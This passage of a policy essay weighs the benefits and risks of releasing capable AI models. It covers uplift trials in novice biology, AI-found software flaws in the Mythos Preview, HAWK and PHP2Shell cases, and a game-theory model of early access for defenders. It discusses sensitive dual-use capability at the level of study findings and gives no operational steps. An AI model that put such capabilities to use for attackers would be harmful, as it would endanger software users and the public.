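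He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three. His argument fits open weights well because nobody can stop a model once its developer publishes the weights, whereas several people can still stop a molecule after a drug researcher advances it. The argument has much less force for a weak model whose worst uses are familiar and manageable under existing laws.

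The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* attacks more directly, arguing that people who acted alone have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that society already discourages such people through punishment, ridicule and lack of money, so a further rule against acting alone would mainly slow progress. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who admit it is "not at all clear" that following the principle throughout history would have been beneficial overall.

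That admission weakens any general rule of deference, but it weakens the narrower claim about weights less. One commenter on the essay points out that the curse assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Slave owners were not, so Tubman had no reason to treat their disagreement as evidence. Developers who disagree about a model's effects are sometimes in the position Bostrom and colleagues describe, where others' doubts are evidence. Another commenter suggests that acting alone may do good until a technology appears whose harm is global and permanent. Others reply that people have said this about new technology in every age.

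The essay's defenders have a stronger point about vetoes. If any one of five regulators can block a release, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging any release, good or harmful, they will block 41% of good releases. Bostrom and colleagues agree that the unilateralist's curse applies to vetoes too, so their principle does not support giving everyone a veto. If publication required three of the five to agree, they would approve less than 1% of harmful releases and block less than 1% of good ones. These figures assume that the regulators judge independently. If all five relied on the developer's own safety tests, their combined error rate would be much closer to the 10% of a single regulator.

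## Whether dual-use capabilities help attackers or defenders more

The hacking and biology abilities that make open weights most dangerous also help people repair software and develop medicines. Whether such an ability does more good than harm depends on how much it helps attackers and defenders, and on which of them can use it first.

Researchers usually measure the danger as uplift, which is how much better a person can do something with a new tool than with the tools already available. In a typical trial, one group gets the internet and an AI system while another gets only the internet, and the uplift is the difference in their success.

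### What uplift leaves out

The harm from attacks, like the harm from drug use, is the product of three factors:

Total harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

An uplift trial measures only how much AI changes an attacker's chance of success, so its result doesn't determine whether total harm rises or falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubles this chance and leads 50% more people to try. Total harm triples if each successful attack does as much harm as before, but it falls by 25% if defenders can use the same AI to prevent three-quarters of the harm from each successful attack.

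Getting better at one step of an attack doesn't help an attacker who fails at another. They may lack money, equipment or patience, or the police may find them first. But even a small increase in an attacker's chance of success matters a great deal if a single success could kill many people.

### Trials with novices in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them access to the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

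The main outcome was whether people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial would have needed about 320 people per group, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

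Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis, which they had not planned in advance, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

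AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done entirely at a computer than with lab work. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Someone who can get the right answer from a chatbot may still be unable to do the lab work.

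Developers' own trials have mostly tested written work. In 2024 OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 50 biology experts and 50 students, and found small improvements that were not statistically significant. Anthropic reported a larger effect in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. People who had up to two days to write a plan scored an average of 25% with the internet alone and 63% with the model, though each group had only about ten people. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, so it added them as a precaution. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on laboratory studies, including one by Anthropic, were very small or short.

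None of these trials establishes an upper limit on what current models can do. Hong's participants struggled most where the models often gave them wrong details, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The need for practical skill has probably changed less. Hong's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. With delays like this, developers are likely to have replaced the models tested in even a well-run laboratory trial by the time its results appear.

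### Benefits to medicine and preparedness

The evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial that Xu and colleagues published in 2025. It tested rentosertib, a drug that the company Insilico Medicine had discovered with AI, in patients with a fatal lung disease. After 12 weeks, average lung capacity had risen by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

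AI can also help people prepare for epidemics. Thadani and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic could predict how the virus would change about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Vaccine developers could use such forecasts to prepare for new variants.

One can't subtract the misuse results from these benefits to get a net effect, because the benefits came from experts using specialised systems, whereas the misuse trials mostly gave general chatbots to novices. But this difference suggests that a developer running a model on its own servers could keep much of the benefit by giving verified researchers more help than anonymous users.

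### Finding, fixing and exploiting software flaws

In software, attackers and defenders often both start by finding a flaw. An attacker then writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A defender has to write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything else, release it and wait for people to install it. Releasing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

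Defenders have advantages too. They can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and a patch protects every computer that installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed.

Finding more software flaws may not make people safer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 paper by Eric Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software. If attackers would never have discovered a flaw, announcing it may only put users who are slow to install the fix at risk. As a hypothetical example, if disclosing a flaw would lead to 1 unit of harm and attackers who discovered it themselves would do 10, disclosure is worthwhile when the chance that they would discover it is above 10%. AI makes flaws easier for everyone to find, which strengthens the case for defenders to look first.

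### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program". It is a fractional deployment in which the developer chooses the recipients. This keeps the capability away from most attackers but leaves no random comparison group.

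Claude Mythos Preview was clearly more capable than earlier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at writing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

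Curl is heavily audited software, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Anthropic could have separated the effect of the new model from the effect of the credits by giving half the organisations, chosen at random, the same credits for an older model.

Writing exploits helps defenders as well as attackers, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A model that improves more at writing exploits than at finding flaws therefore does not necessarily favour attackers. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, both of which maintainers with little time need.

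*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that by May, early fears that the model could greatly increase hacking looked exaggerated. Few people had access to it, however, so this is weak evidence about what a public release would have done. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) gives a better reason for calm. It reports that early users still needed skilled people to direct the models and check their results. This checking may slow defenders more than attackers, though, because an attacker can check an exploit by trying it on a target.

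### A flaw found before anyone relied on the system

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work needed to recover a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but doubling the key size to restore their strength would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

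Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing it, and they withdrew the scheme. The security company Entrust argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) that the evaluation process worked. This seems right, since nobody had deployed HAWK and there were no systems for attackers to break into or users to patch. Without the discovery, the US might have adopted a weak standard, and anyone who later found the flaw could have kept it secret.

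This is the clearest case in which the capability helped defenders, but the benefit depended on timing. The same discovery about a widely used system could have been dangerous for years while organisations replaced the system. Anthropic says researchers still need to work out how to respond if a model finds such a flaw.

Checking results could also become a bottleneck. The researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it. In a second project, Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

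### The PHP flaws

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two serious flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the maintainers had known about the problem. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that researchers had found concerning bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026 a team called Calif used AI to help develop working exploits.

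Calif told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. Over several months, the people coordinating the response gave fixes to the largest web hosts before the planned public release on 21 October. This also gave defenders early access, but to the patch rather than the AI model.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, and *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that details leaked one day before the patch's planned release. Whittaker thinks the early attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). That may be true, since Calif had its exploits months earlier, but at least one attacker also knew of the flaws before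 the public had a patch.

After the release, many server operators had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and whether it had installed correctly (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet succeeded (Constantin, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, 2026). Six days later, Corvin reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries (*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, 2026). OffSeq, which tracks security threats, said millions of servers were still vulnerable.

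In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't show whether it had, because early patches and the hurried response may have prevented others. But the flaws were also hard to exploit, so the response may have looked more successful than it was.

Whether AI did more good than harm here depends on what would have happened without Calif's work. If nobody else would have built the exploits, the discovery brought break-ins and expensive emergency work for little gain. If attackers would have built them within a year or two, the discovery probably prevented much worse damage, since the large hosts would otherwise have had no warning. The second possibility is more likely now that even open models can build exploits.

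### How *The Oracle's Gambit* models early access

Landolt and colleagues treat this race as a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company moves first and decides how many weeks the defender may use a new model before the attacker gets it. Zero weeks means a public release. It can also impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model.

The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action per week. A better AI model makes their actions more likely to succeed. Once released, a patch reaches about another 11% of computers each week, so all of them have it after nine weeks. An attacker with a working exploit does damage every week in proportion to the share of computers without the patch.

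With Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance of success is 31% for finding a flaw and 26% for writing an exploit, so an attacker needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks. The defender's weekly chances are 31% for finding the flaw, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. Releasing the patch takes another week, so the defender needs an average of 10.2 weeks. The table gives these averages for each policy, assuming that the early access lasts long enough and the attacker does not learn from the patch.

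| Policy | Model used by the defender | Model used by the attacker | Weeks until the patch is out | Weeks until the exploit works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Public release | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Early access | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

A public release saves the defender 3 weeks but the attacker 4.6. On average, the patch comes out before the exploit only if the defender gets early access. In the full game with two flaws, the company's best choice is to give the defender 24 weeks of early access. Attacks are then about a fifth less frequent than after a public release.

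This head start should be longer when the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one, and when there are more flaws to fix. With only one flaw, the best head start for Mythos Preview falls from 24 weeks to 12. The head start should be shorter when delaying the public release costs more. Landolt and colleagues set the weekly cost of delay at 5% of the weekly damage from an exploit that works on every computer. They had no data for this figure and chose it from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor as long as possible.

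The chances of success are also estimates, made by five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, who read test results for each model. When Landolt and colleagues varied these estimates for successive generations of models, early access remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases. But this doesn't test the structure of the game, which guarantees that early access helps the defender more than a public release does, since early access only takes something away from the attacker. It is harder to say whether this advantage is worth the delay, because nobody has measured what is lost by waiting.

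### How well the model fits the cases

The game has only one AI company, so the attacker can't get an equally good model from anyone else. In reality, a rival can end the head start. A 168-day head start from the announcement of Mythos Preview would have lasted until 22 September, but by then the open model GLM-5.3, with a similar ability to write exploits, was available. In June, Uren reported that the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. But Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws by then, so a head start can be useful even if a rival cuts it short.

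The single defender in the game can also easily reach everyone. In the PHP case, large hosts could install a fix early, but many small operators didn't know they needed one. A longer head start doesn't protect servers that never get the patch. Funding maintainers or automatic updates might help more. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same.

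Giving more defenders early access protects more software but makes leaks more likely. If each of 50 organisations independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 40%. The game leaves out this risk. It also assumes that the defender can see how far the attacker has got, whereas nobody knows how the first PHP attackers learned of the flaws. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that real defenders lack this knowledge but argue that the gap doesn't change the choice of policy.

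Other assumptions make the danger look greater than it may be. The attacker in the game wants only to do as much damage as possible and never holds back to save money or avoid attention. The known PHP break-ins were much more limited than those such an attacker would have carried out.

HAWK doesn't fit the game, because nobody used it and there was no race to install a patch. For systems still under review, it may be best to give access to many independent experts, since the designers can withdraw a weak system before anyone depends on it.

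Together, the cases give moderate support to early access for maintainers of widely used software who can act on what they find. They do not support delaying general release until every flaw is fixed, which would never happen. A developer can also shorten the wait for ordinary users by releasing the model with safeguards that block hacking requests, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

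### Why early access suits software better than biology

Finding a software flaw often shows a programmer what to repair. Researchers who learn that a disease could become more dangerous still have to develop a treatment, test it in people, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Studying the danger may also create information that would help an attacker.

These steps take much longer than releasing a patch. In 2020, the fastest vaccine programme in history took about 11 months to go from the published virus genome to approval. A year after that, about four in ten people worldwide had not received a dose. If the defender in *The Oracle's Gambit* also needed 11 months to get a vaccine approved, a 24-week head start would end before anyone was protected.

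The difference has exceptions. Some old devices never receive software updates, so their owners have to replace them. Some defences against disease, such as better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment, work against many threats, so governments can prepare them without knowing which one will appear. But these defences depend more on money and construction than on a few months of access to a better model.

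AI may still help vaccine researchers enough to justify giving it to them. But a fixed date for public release makes less sense in biology, because the danger may be just as great after the researchers' head start as before it. A developer might instead have to spend years checking who its users are, until better defences exist.
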